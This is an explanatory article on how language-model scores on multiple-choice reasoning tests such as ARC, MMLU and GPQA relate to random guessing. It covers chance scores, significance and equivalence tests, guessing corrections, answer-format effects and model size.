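# How language-model accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning tests depends on model size, question difficulty and random guessing

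## Multiple-choice reasoning tests and the score that guessing earns

A multiple-choice reasoning test asks questions that require some inference as well as recall, and gives a short list of possible answers to each, one of them correct. Researchers use such tests to measure language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a computer can mark the answers at once and nobody has to judge the wording. But a test-taker who picks at random still gets some answers right, about a quarter of them when there are four options. A score of 25% on a four-option test can therefore come from a model that knows nothing about the subject, and a score of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions there were.

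A result from 2018 illustrates the problem well. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of science questions from US school tests, in two parts: an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. They then ran the question-answering systems of the day on both, along with a "guess-all" baseline that ticks every option and collects the matching fraction of a mark. Their scores, in percent:

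| System | How it answers | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | searches 14 million science sentences for the question plus each option | 20.26 | 62.55 |
| TupleInference | matches the question against facts extracted from retrieved sentences | 23.83 | 60.81 |
| DecompAttn | neural network that judges whether a retrieved sentence implies an answer | 24.34 | 58.27 |
| Guess-all | ticks every option | 25.02 | 25.02 |
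| DGEM-OpenIE | like DecompAttn, with a graph of the sentence's structure | 26.41 | 57.45 |
| BiDAF | neural network that marks the answer in retrieved text | 26.54 | 50.11 |
| TableILP | looks for links between facts stored in tables | 26.97 | 36.15 |
| DGEM | like DGEM-OpenIE, with a proprietary parser | 27.11 | 58.97 |

The best system on the Challenge Set beat guessing by about two points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range that luck alone can produce, was plus or minus 2.5 points, so the lead is not evidence of skill. Most of the same systems scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set, so they were not broken. Plain retrieval scored almost five points *below* guessing on the Challenge Set, too far to be luck. Clark and colleagues suspect that it picked the same wrong answers that an earlier version of the search had picked.

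### How ARC separates easy questions from hard ones

The gap between the two columns depends on how Clark and colleagues divided the questions. They ran two simple programs on every question, rather than asking teachers or children which ones were hard, and put a question in the Challenge Set only if both programs answered it incorrectly.

The first program, the retrieval solver, takes the question, adds one of the options, and sends the whole string to a search engine over about 50 billion words and word pieces of web text. It keeps the best-matching sentence that shares at least one content word with the question and one with the option, notes the engine's score, repeats this for every option and picks the highest. The second is a word co-occurrence solver. It measures how much more often two words or short phrases *x* and *y* appear within ten words of each other than they would if they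 were unrelated, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log\frac{P(x\text{ near }y)}{P(x)\times P(y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the two phrases appear together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The solver averages this over every pairing of a phrase from the question with a phrase from the option, and picks the option with the highest average.

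One Easy question reads "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" The choices are speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. Many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure, and the words "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together, so both programs answer correctly. One correct program would have been enough to keep the question out of the Challenge Set. A Challenge question reads "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The right answer is luster, and the other choices are mass, weight and hardness. Few pages state that luster is visible, and "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass", so the search program finds no sentence with the answer and the co-occurrence program picks a wrong option.

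The filter makes the 2018 result somewhat less striking. Nearly all the systems in the table begin with a text search, and Clark and colleagues partly attribute the poor scores to this, because such a search favors sentences that resemble the question and misses pairs of sentences that answer it only together. Questions that one search program has already failed will tend to defeat other programs built on search. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, had people pick out relevant sentences from the science text that accompanies ARC. On a subset of the questions, a reading-comprehension model gained 42 points when it received those sentences, so the low scores were not mainly due to missing facts.

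### The chance score

Some vocabulary makes the arithmetic easier. An *item* is one test question together with its options and its marked correct answer. A *distractor* is a wrong option, so the mineral item has three. The *chance score* is the accuracy that uniform random guessing earns on average. If item $q$ in a test $Q$ has $k_q$ options, a random pick is right with probability $1/k_q$, and the chance score is the mean of these probabilities:

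$$\text{chance score}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{k_q}$$

When every question has the same number of options, the expected score from random guessing is 100% divided by that number, which is 50% for two options, 25% for four, 10% for ten and 6.25% for sixteen.

When the items on a test have different numbers of options, the chance score is the average of the probabilities of guessing each item correctly. If a ten-item test has two items with two options, six with four and two with five, a guesser expects 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.9 correct answers, so the chance score is 29%. Averaging the option counts first gives 3.8 options per item and a chance score of 26.3%. This is too low because, compared with a four-option item, a two-option item adds 0.25 to the expected number of correct answers, while a five-option item subtracts only 0.05.

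*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculates a chance score of 28% for the multiple-choice part of real exams, where the number of options varies. Two small models, LLaMA and Mathstral, scored 31.0% and 21.9%. Assuming a chance score of 25% would make LLaMA's margin over guessing look like six points instead of three. The paper treats neither model as significantly better than guessing.

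The chance score is an average over many random guessers, and any single guesser will score somewhat above or below it. The guess-all baseline avoids this variation by scoring $1/k$ of a mark on every item with $k$ options. On ARC, where items have three to five options, the baseline scores 25.02% because the three-option items (33% each) and the five-option items (20% each) almost cancel out.

Guessing hardly helps on a free-response test, where the test-taker has to produce the answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, asks for a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand tries on average. A weak model that solves 3 of 30 AIME problems has therefore shown some ability, whereas guessing alone earns the same 10% on average on a ten-option test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026)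 accounts for this difference when it estimates models' abilities from their answers, by setting the probability of a lucky guess to $1/k$ for an item with $k$ options and to zero for a free-response item.

Changing a test's format therefore changes what its scores mean, even if the questions stay the same. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA (2026) turned SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into a multiple-choice test for convenience. One change to the training data raised a model's accuracy on this version from 40.2% to 50.2%, but NVIDIA warns that neither score is directly comparable with scores on the original.

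### Four tests that recur

**ARC** has 7,787 items, which examiners wrote for grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 13). The Challenge Set contains 2,590 of them, and researchers usually report scores on its 1,172 test items. ARC is unrelated to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, whose puzzles require the solver to produce a colored grid. *PotARCin* (2026) tests models on ARC-AGI.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced **MMLU**, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Much of it is practice material for real examinations. Random guessing earns 25% on average. Online crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 90%.

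**MMLU-Pro** is a harder version of MMLU with a lower chance score. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) discarded 5,886 MMLU items that more than half of a panel of eight small models could answer, added problems from other sources, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors to bring each item from four options to ten. Reviewers then removed any distractor that was actually correct. As a result, 83% of the 12,032 items have ten options, and the average is 9.47. The remaining 17% must average about seven options, which puts the chance score near 11%, compared with 10% if every item had ten options.

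**GPQA** is one of the harder tests. It has 448 four-option questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field score 65%. Skilled people from other fields score 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with web access, nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Most published results use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

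The chance score on GPQA Diamond is 25%, but models can score lower. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the test itself, recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. These models often failed to state their choice in the required format, and Epoch AI's marking program gives no points for such answers, even if the choice is correct.

### Language models and their size

None of the 2018 systems was a language model of the present kind. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this using numerical weights called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model gives real text a high probability. *Model size* is the number of parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in four sizes from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Nemotron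 3 Ultra has 550 billion but uses only 55 billion of them to process each token, because it is a "mixture of experts" that sends each token through a few of its many parts.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

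Larger models often take more compute to train, but not always. Among the small open models that *Arkios* (2026) lists for comparison, Pythia-1.4B was trained on 300 billion tokens and TinyLlama-1.1B on 3 trillion. TinyLlama is smaller but took roughly eight times the compute, and it scored 30% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 26% for Pythia.

### From chance to 97%, and what remains to explain

Large models now answer nearly all ARC-Challenge questions correctly. In June 2026 *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reported scores between 95.2% and 97.4% for five open base models, which are trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the test effectively saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate good models. GPQA Diamond is also approaching saturation.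 GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and the open models that *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) compares score between 76% and 91%.

Larger models generally score higher on ARC, but size does not seem to be the only factor. Models of about a billion parameters score a few points above the 25% expected from guessing, and models of several hundred billion score close to the ceiling. But Arkios, an English-Nepali model comparable in size to Pythia-1.4B and TinyLlama, scored 41.7%. Its developers attribute part of the gap to training text that consisted mostly of educational web pages, which suit a school science test.

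The systems of 2018 were much less accurate on ARC's Challenge Set than on its Easy Set. However, the Challenge Set contains questions that were hard for two text-matching programs, and the two sets have nearly the same mix of school grades. Questions that are difficult for a twelve-year-old may not be difficult for a model, and vice versa.

A score at chance can be harder to interpret now than in 2018, when it was natural to conclude that the systems could not reason about science. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ran current models on 500 ARC-Challenge items. Without worked examples, Gemma-4-26B-A4B answered 92.2% correctly and its much smaller relative Gemma-4-E2B answered 76.2%. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a model trained specifically to work through problems, got 24.8%, about what guessing would earn. That score does not show whether the model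 lacked the science or knew many of the answers but never stated them in a form the marking program could read.

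## Testing whether a score differs from guessing

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning answered 124 of 500 ARC-Challenge items correctly, one fewer than random guessing earns on average. This score is consistent with guessing, but a model that knew a few of the answers could also have got it through bad luck, and a pure guesser could easily have scored 27%. How much we can infer from a score near 25% depends on how much guessers' scores vary, which depends mostly on the number of items.

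### How far luck moves a score

Suppose a guesser picks one option at random on each item, independently of its other picks. The number of correct answers, $X$, then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With $n$ items and a probability $p$ of guessing each one correctly,

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose which $k$ items the guesser gets right, and the rest is the probability of each of those ways. Over many guessers the scores average $p$, and their typical distance from $p$ is the standard error:

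$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 1,172 test items of ARC-Challenge and a chance score of 25%, the standard error is 1.3 points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the average, which gives the interval of plus or minus 2.5 points that Clark and colleagues used in 2018. With only 100 hard items, the standard error is 4.3 points and the interval is plus or minus 8.5, so scores of 17% and 33% are both consistent with guessing. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many items.

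The binomial test adds up the probabilities of getting $k$ or more items right by guessing, where $k$ is the number the model got right. If the sum (the p-value) is below 5%, the score counts as significantly above chance. The test is one-sided because only high scores are evidence of knowledge.

Ebika (2026), in *CamSpokenNLI*, applies the test to a very small dataset of 114 items. Each item gives two sentences in Cameroon Pidgin English, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gets 38 right on average. A model needs 47 correct answers to pass, which gives a p-value just under 5%, compared with about 7% for 46. Ebika also trained a model on Pidgin items and tested it in Camfranglais, a mixed French-English-Pidgin variety, on situations that were not in its training data. Its accuracy averaged 40.1%, which is about seven points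 above chance but just below the passing score.

Models trained and tested in the same variety did score above chance, at 44.7% and 46.2%. But their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of models that saw only the second sentence of each pair. So a score above chance shows that something in the items pointed to the answers, but not necessarily that the model made the inference the test was meant to measure.

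The same formula gives an interval around a model's own score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions and replaces $p$ with the observed score. For Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, the 95% interval is 21.0% to 28.6%.

All of this assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. MGSM, a mathematics test, poses each of its 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in Spanish too. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage. *KinyaMed* (2026) notes that when items are generated from a small stock of seed phrases, the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. Software such as *evalci*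 (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole groups of related items.

The binomial formula fits a true random guesser, which picks independently even on two versions of the same question. But a model that cannot solve the questions may still give the same answer to all ten translations of each one. Its score then varies more than the formula predicts, so it will pass the significance test by luck more than 5% of the time.

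### How many items a test needs

A test can also miss real knowledge. Its *power* is the probability of a significant result when the model really is better than chance by a stated amount. If the chance score is $c$ and the model's true score is $s$, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when the number of items is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{c(1-c)}+0.842\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{s-c}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets the threshold at a score that only 5% of guessers would exceed, and the 0.842 ensures that 80% of models with the true score $s$ would exceed it. Distinguishing a true score of 30% from a chance score of 25% therefore requires about 480 items. The table applies the same reasoning to four-option tests of different sizes.

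| Test | Items | Standard error of a guesser | Range holding 95% of guessers | True score needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of hard items | 100 | 4.3 points | 16.5–33.5% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.1 points | 19–31% | 33% |
| GPQA, full set | 448 | 2.0 points | 21–29% | 30% |
| ARC-Challenge, test items | 1,172 | 1.3 points | 22.5–27.5% | 28% |

On GPQA Diamond, a model with a true accuracy of 30% scores significantly above chance a little less than half the time.

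The number of items needed to tell a score from guessing depends heavily on the true score, which nobody knows in advance. It is about 125 if the true score is 35%, but nearly 3,000 if it is 27%. *KinyaMed* shows the same sensitivity for high scores. Demonstrating that a system catches more than 91% of critical cases takes 365 such cases if the true rate is 95%, but 1,535 if it is 93%.

On a very large test, by contrast, even a very poor score can be significantly above chance. On all 15,908 MMLU questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about a third of a percentage point, so 26% is significantly above the 25% expected from guessing.

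### Why "not significantly above chance" does not mean "equal to chance"

On a test with ten four-option items, a model needs six correct answers to pass the binomial test. A model with a true score of 40% gets that many only about one time in six. Otherwise, an evaluator could truthfully report that the model was "not significantly better than chance", and a reader might conclude that it was guessing, when the result mostly reflects the size of the test.

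An evaluator needs an *equivalence test* to support the claim that a model performs at chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) sets out the standard procedure for a related problem, testing whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could be above the margin, and the other whether it could be below the negative of the margin. If both tests reject those possibilities at the 5% level, the two scores are equivalent within the margin. The evaluator can check this by seeing whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

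The 90% interval for Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning runs from 21.6% to 28.0%. Under the tested conditions, its accuracy was therefore within five points of chance (20% to 30%), but the data do not show that it was within two points (23% to 27%). On GPQA Diamond, a score of 25% has a 90% interval of plus or minus 5.1 points, which is slightly too wide to show even that a model is within five points of chance.

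Equivalence takes more items than one might expect. If the true score is exactly 25%, an 80% probability of passing requires

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,c(1-c)}{m^2}$$

items for a margin of $m$, which comes to about 640 for five points and 4,000 for two. Singh's planning formula has 0.842 where this one has 1.282. The smaller number gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero, because the score can miss the margin on either side, so his sample sizes are too low for the 80% he intends.

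An evaluator has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the result, or they can always pick one that fits. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) is more careful. It reports equivalence tests with a two-point margin on 1,037 items from the American law-school admission test, but not on a single official test of 77 items, which is too small for that margin.

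Even a proper equivalence result applies only to the total score. In 145 of the comparisons Singh collected, the original and compressed models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Similarly, a model can match a guesser's total while reliably answering some items correctly and others incorrectly.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used an equivalence test to compare language models' accuracy with chance. He altered the internal computation of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their replies with those from unaltered runs. On a scale where 50% is guessing, the advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. Random guessing would vary by more than that over his 11,216 pairs of trials. The bound is probably so tight because some models hardly varied their replies; one gave the same reply every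 time. Ferrara also trained a model to detect such changes, and it scored almost perfectly on the same test, so the test could detect the ability where it existed. This kind of check is useful for any chance-level result, because a broken test also produces chance scores.

### Correcting a score for guessing

Once a score is clearly above chance, the next step is to estimate how much of it is luck. Assume that the model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then $K+(1-K)c$, and solving for $K$ gives *chance-corrected accuracy*:

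$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the other 80 would be expected to get 20 of those right, for a total of 40. With ten options, the same 40% becomes 33%, because guessing yields fewer correct answers.

Teachers get the same number by taking off marks for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts $1/(k-1)$ for a wrong one on an item with $k$ options. In the example above, that is 40 − 60/3 = 20. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) told 31 models about this penalty and let them decline to answer. Their ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy, although some models, such as Command-R+, often declined and others, such as GPT-5, rarely did.

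When items have different numbers of options, the correction for guessing should be made item by item, as *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, does. For example, if a model gets 50 of 100 two-option items and 60 of 100 five-option items right, then by the formula it knows none of the first set and half of the second, or 25% of the answers overall. Applying the formula once to the totals (55% accuracy, 35% chance) gives 31%, which is too high.

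On a four-option test, correcting for guessing increases both a score's distance from chance and its standard error by a third, so a result that was not significant before the correction is still not significant after it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the same formula to measure how often a model's judgment of its own output agrees with what it set out to produce. On one of their checks, GPT-5 scored −0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The standard error was 0.16, so the score is too imprecise to show whether GPT-5 did better or worse than guessing.

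The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly. A model that can rule out some options and then guesses among the rest scores above chance without knowing any answer outright. A model that has learned something false picks the matching distractor every time and does worse than a guesser. Plain retrieval scored 20.26% on ARC's Challenge Set, which the formula corrects to −6%. No system can know a negative share of the answers, so the assumption must be wrong for plain retrieval.

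### The best of many attempts

Language models are sensitive to wording, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best score. The best of several random guessers also scores higher, on average, than a single guesser. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) therefore propose comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ items right, the probability that the best of $t$ guessers gets at most $k$ right is $F(k)^t$. They use this to calculate the best guesser's average score, which they call the *maximum random baseline*.

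On a test of 100 four-option questions, the best of ten random guessers scores about 32% on average, seven points above the chance score. The best of 200 guessers averages about 37%. Longer tests reduce this gap, so the best of ten guessers averages about 30% on GPQA Diamond and 27% on ARC-Challenge.

Beating this baseline is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing, because the best random guesser beats it nearly half the time. Yauney and Mimno also give the corresponding p-value, which is $1-F(k-1)^t$ when the best score is $k$ correct answers. On 100 four-option items, a single prompt needs at least 33 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level, and the best of ten prompts needs at least 38.

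They tried this on six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to make the tasks harder, using 16 tasks and 200 choices of worked examples for the prompt. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance score in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the maximum random baseline. In published results that they reanalyzed, this share was between 3% and 10%, partly because those models were better at the tasks.

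The stricter baseline may be set too high, because its calculation treats the attempts as independent. Two prompts for the same model tend to produce similar answers, so 200 prompts may amount to far fewer independent guesses. Yauney and Mimno also checked how well each baseline predicted whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on fresh items. The ordinary chance score was right slightly more often (82% against 79%), but it accepted many more prompts that then failed. The stricter baseline therefore seems the better choice for someone who wants to claim that a model is not guessing.

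Testing many models has the same effect as testing many prompts. In the 2018 ARC table, the best system, DGEM, scored 27.11% on the Challenge Set. Taken alone, that score has a one-sided p-value of about 5%, near the usual significance threshold. But Clark and colleagues tested seven systems, and the best of seven independent guessers does that well about 30% of the time. Holm's procedure, a common remedy included in *evalci*, would require the best of the seven to have a p-value below 0.7%.

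### Answer keys and models that favor some answers

Uniform guessing earns the chance score on average, whatever the answer key. If C were correct on every four-option item, a uniform guesser would still pick it a quarter of the time. But models tend to favor some options over others, so their scores can depend on the key. If C is correct on 30% of the items, a model that always picks C scores 30%.

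Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, report two baselines for this, alongside uniform guessing. The *majority-class baseline* is the score from always giving the most common correct answer. The *prediction-based baseline* keeps the model's own preferences but cuts their connection to the questions. If the model gives answer $i$ with frequency $p_i$, and $i$ is correct with frequency $q_i$, the baseline is

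$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

When all four letters are correct equally often, every $q_i$ is 1/4, so the sum is 1/4 however often the model picks each letter. Balancing the answer key therefore removes any advantage from picking some letters more often than others.

Shuffling the options does not help when a model favors an answer for its content. Chen and colleagues asked models to name the emotion in a recording or its transcript, and shuffled the options. In one condition every transcript was neutral, so "neutral" was always the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% there, against 12.5% for uniform guessing. But its prediction-based baseline was also 96.6%, because it answered "neutral" almost every time, and a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. When the same model was given the recordings, where the emotions varied, it scored 34.9% against a prediction-based baseline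 of 12.8%, so the lower score is better evidence of ability.

A score can also beat some baselines but not others. On sarcastic speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 38.5% from audio alone. Uniform guessing would score 10%, guessing according to the model's own answer preferences would score 29.5%, and always naming the most common emotion would score 39.0%. So the model picked up something from the recordings, but it would have scored as well without them by always naming the most common emotion.

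### Asking the same question again

Another way to separate knowledge from luck is to ask each question several times. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, calculate what a guesser achieves in ten trials of one five-option item:

| Correct answers in ten trials | Probability for a guesser |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.893 |
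| At least 3 | 0.322 |
| At least 6 | 0.006 |
| All 10 | 0.0000001 |

Crediting an item only if at least six of ten answers are correct would lower the chance score from 20% to 0.6% with five options and from 25% to about 2% with four.

The calculation assumes a fresh guess each time. A model that gives the same reply whenever it sees the same text will be right ten times or not at all, and repetition shows nothing. Cavalin and colleagues therefore change the options between trials: they shuffle them, replace a distractor with "none of the above", or pair the correct answer with a single distractor. (In a pair a guesser is right half the time, so the table does not apply directly to these versions.)

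Scores fell sharply when models had to answer every version of a question correctly. On ARC-Challenge, Granite 3.0 8B fell from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 72% to 7%. Llama's 65-point drop doesn't measure how often it guessed, because even a model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 26 versions of a five-option question right only about a quarter of the time. Requiring full consistency rules out luck, but it also excludes many answers that the model knows only unreliably.

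Miller warns against counting repeated answers as extra items, because ten answers to each of 198 questions are not 1,980 independent observations. The right approach is to average the answers to each question and then compute the standard error across questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one still lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models, from 13.2 points to 7.5 in his 198-question example. Further repeats add little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

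### A worked example from data-structures exams

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, the chance score was 28%, and two small models from 2024, Mathstral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, scored 21.9% and 31.0%. The paper sampled 200 questions, and its percentages imply that 170 were multiple-choice. Each model answered every question ten times, five with a plain prompt and five with a request to work step by step, which makes about 1,700 multiple-choice answers per model. Whether the scores differ significantly from chance depends on whether the sample size is the number of questions or the number of answers.

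If all 1,700 answers count as independent, the standard error of a guesser's score is 1.1 points, and 95% of guessers score between 26% and 30%. LLaMA would then be significantly above chance and Mathstral far below it. If only the 170 questions count as independent, the standard error is 3.4 points, and both scores fall within the guessing range of 21% to 35%.

A guesser that picks afresh every time would produce 1,700 independent answers, so the narrow range shows that neither model behaved like that. But a model with no ability to solve the questions can still tend to choose the same option each time a question is repeated, and then ten answers provide little more information than one. The wide range allows for this, and it supports the paper's conclusion that neither model did significantly better than guessing.

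LLaMA could still be better than guessing despite failing the test, because with 170 questions a model needs a true accuracy of about 37% for an 80% chance of passing. LLaMA's 90% interval, roughly 25% to 37%, is also too wide to show that its accuracy is within five points of chance. Its chance-corrected accuracy is 4%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude 3.5 on the same exams. The paper's introduction gives a different raw accuracy for LLaMA, 27.85%, which would remove its small lead over guessing.

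Mathstral's below-chance score is odder, since neither knowledge nor uniform guessing pulls a score below chance. The paper required the final answer to be a number that matched exactly, so a reply in any other form counted as wrong, even if it identified the correct option.

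## How a model's answer is read, and why small models can fail the format

Exact matching, as in the data-structures exams, is only one way to turn a language model's output into a choice among options, and a small model's score can depend heavily on the method used. Falcon-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scores 81% on a set of science questions with one method and 25%, the score expected from random guessing, with another.

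### One question, three procedures

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two usual ways of testing base models with a question from ARC's Easy Set, "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In the *letter format*, the model reads the question, the four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator then compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token. The item counts as correct if B, the label for iron, has the highest probability of the four. The model therefore has to choose an option and then produce its label, which is connected with iron only in this prompt.

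In the *completion format*, the evaluator tests each option separately. It puts "iron" after "Answer:", records the probability the model assigns to it, does the same for the other three options, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. This is close to how a base model is trained to predict text, so the model needs no practice with lists or labels. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) calls this format cloze-style and the other symbol-based.

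The completion format puts long answers at a disadvantage because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. Evaluators correct for this with one of several normalizations. In the formulas below, $q$ is the question, $a$ is an option and $u$ is the prompt "Answer:" without a question. The scores are averages, in percent, over 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested. OpenBookQA is another four-option science test.

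| Normalization | Score of option $a$ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ | 77.0 | 43.7 | 33.0 |
| By token | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ / number of tokens in $a$ | 76.5 | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| By character | $\ln P(a\mid q)$ / number of characters in $a$ | 78.7 | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| By prior probability | $\ln\dfrac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a\mid u)}$ | 70.0 | 49.0 | 54.1 |

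The prior-probability version measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. This is pointwise mutual information, which was also calculated by the co-occurrence solver used in building ARC's Challenge Set, but from word counts instead of a language model's probabilities. This normalization helps when the correct answer has unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". But it can also mislead. Suppose a model gives iron a probability of 0.30 with the question and 0.001 without it, and gives basalt 0.08 and 0.0001. Iron is the more probable answer, but the normalization picks basalt because the question multiplied basalt's probability by 800 and iron's by only 300.

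The choice of normalization can move a model's score from below chance to above it. On OpenBookQA, Pythia-1B scored 20.2% without normalization and 40.4% with prior-probability normalization.

In the third procedure, the evaluator asks the model to reason step by step, and a program then searches the reply for the final answer. The model has to follow the instruction, reach a conclusion before it hits the token limit, and state the conclusion in a form that the program recognizes. The letter and completion formats always give the evaluator one of the four options, but a written reply may contain no readable answer, or the program may misread it. For example, if the model begins by ruling out option A, a program that takes the first option letter it finds will record A.

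### Fifteen base models in both formats

Gu and colleagues ran their 15 models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice tests in the letter and completion formats. Each prompt began with five worked examples. The table gives the ARC results in percent, sorted by letter-format score on the Challenge Set.

| Model | Challenge, letter | Challenge, completion | Easy, letter | Easy, completion |
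|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.3 | 38.6 | 25.4 | 68.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 24.3 | 69.5 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 24.9 | 72.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 27.0 | 78.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 25.3 | 80.6 |
| MPT-7B | 27.9 | 45.7 | 27.5 | 78.0 |
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 28.1 | 45.3 | 25.1 | 78.8 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 75.3 |
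| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 70.6 | 84.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 59.6 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 97.7 | 89.6 |

The first eight models are near chance on the Challenge Set in the letter format. Six of their scores fall between 22.5% and 27.5%, the range that contains 95% of random guessers' scores, and the other two are just above it. In the completion format, the same models score between 31% and 50%, clearly above chance. Their letter scores on the Easy Set are also near 25%, although they answer 63% to 81% of those questions correctly in the completion format. An evaluator who used only the letter format would conclude that these models know almost no school science.

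In the letter format, no model scored between 28.1% and 50.6% on the Challenge Set, while the completion scores are spread fairly evenly from 31% to 69%. Answering by letter would produce such a gap if it were a skill that a model either has or lacks. The two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters are consistent with this explanation. The later one, OLMo-7B-0424, scored only 5 points higher than the earlier one in the completion format but 40 points higher in the letter format.

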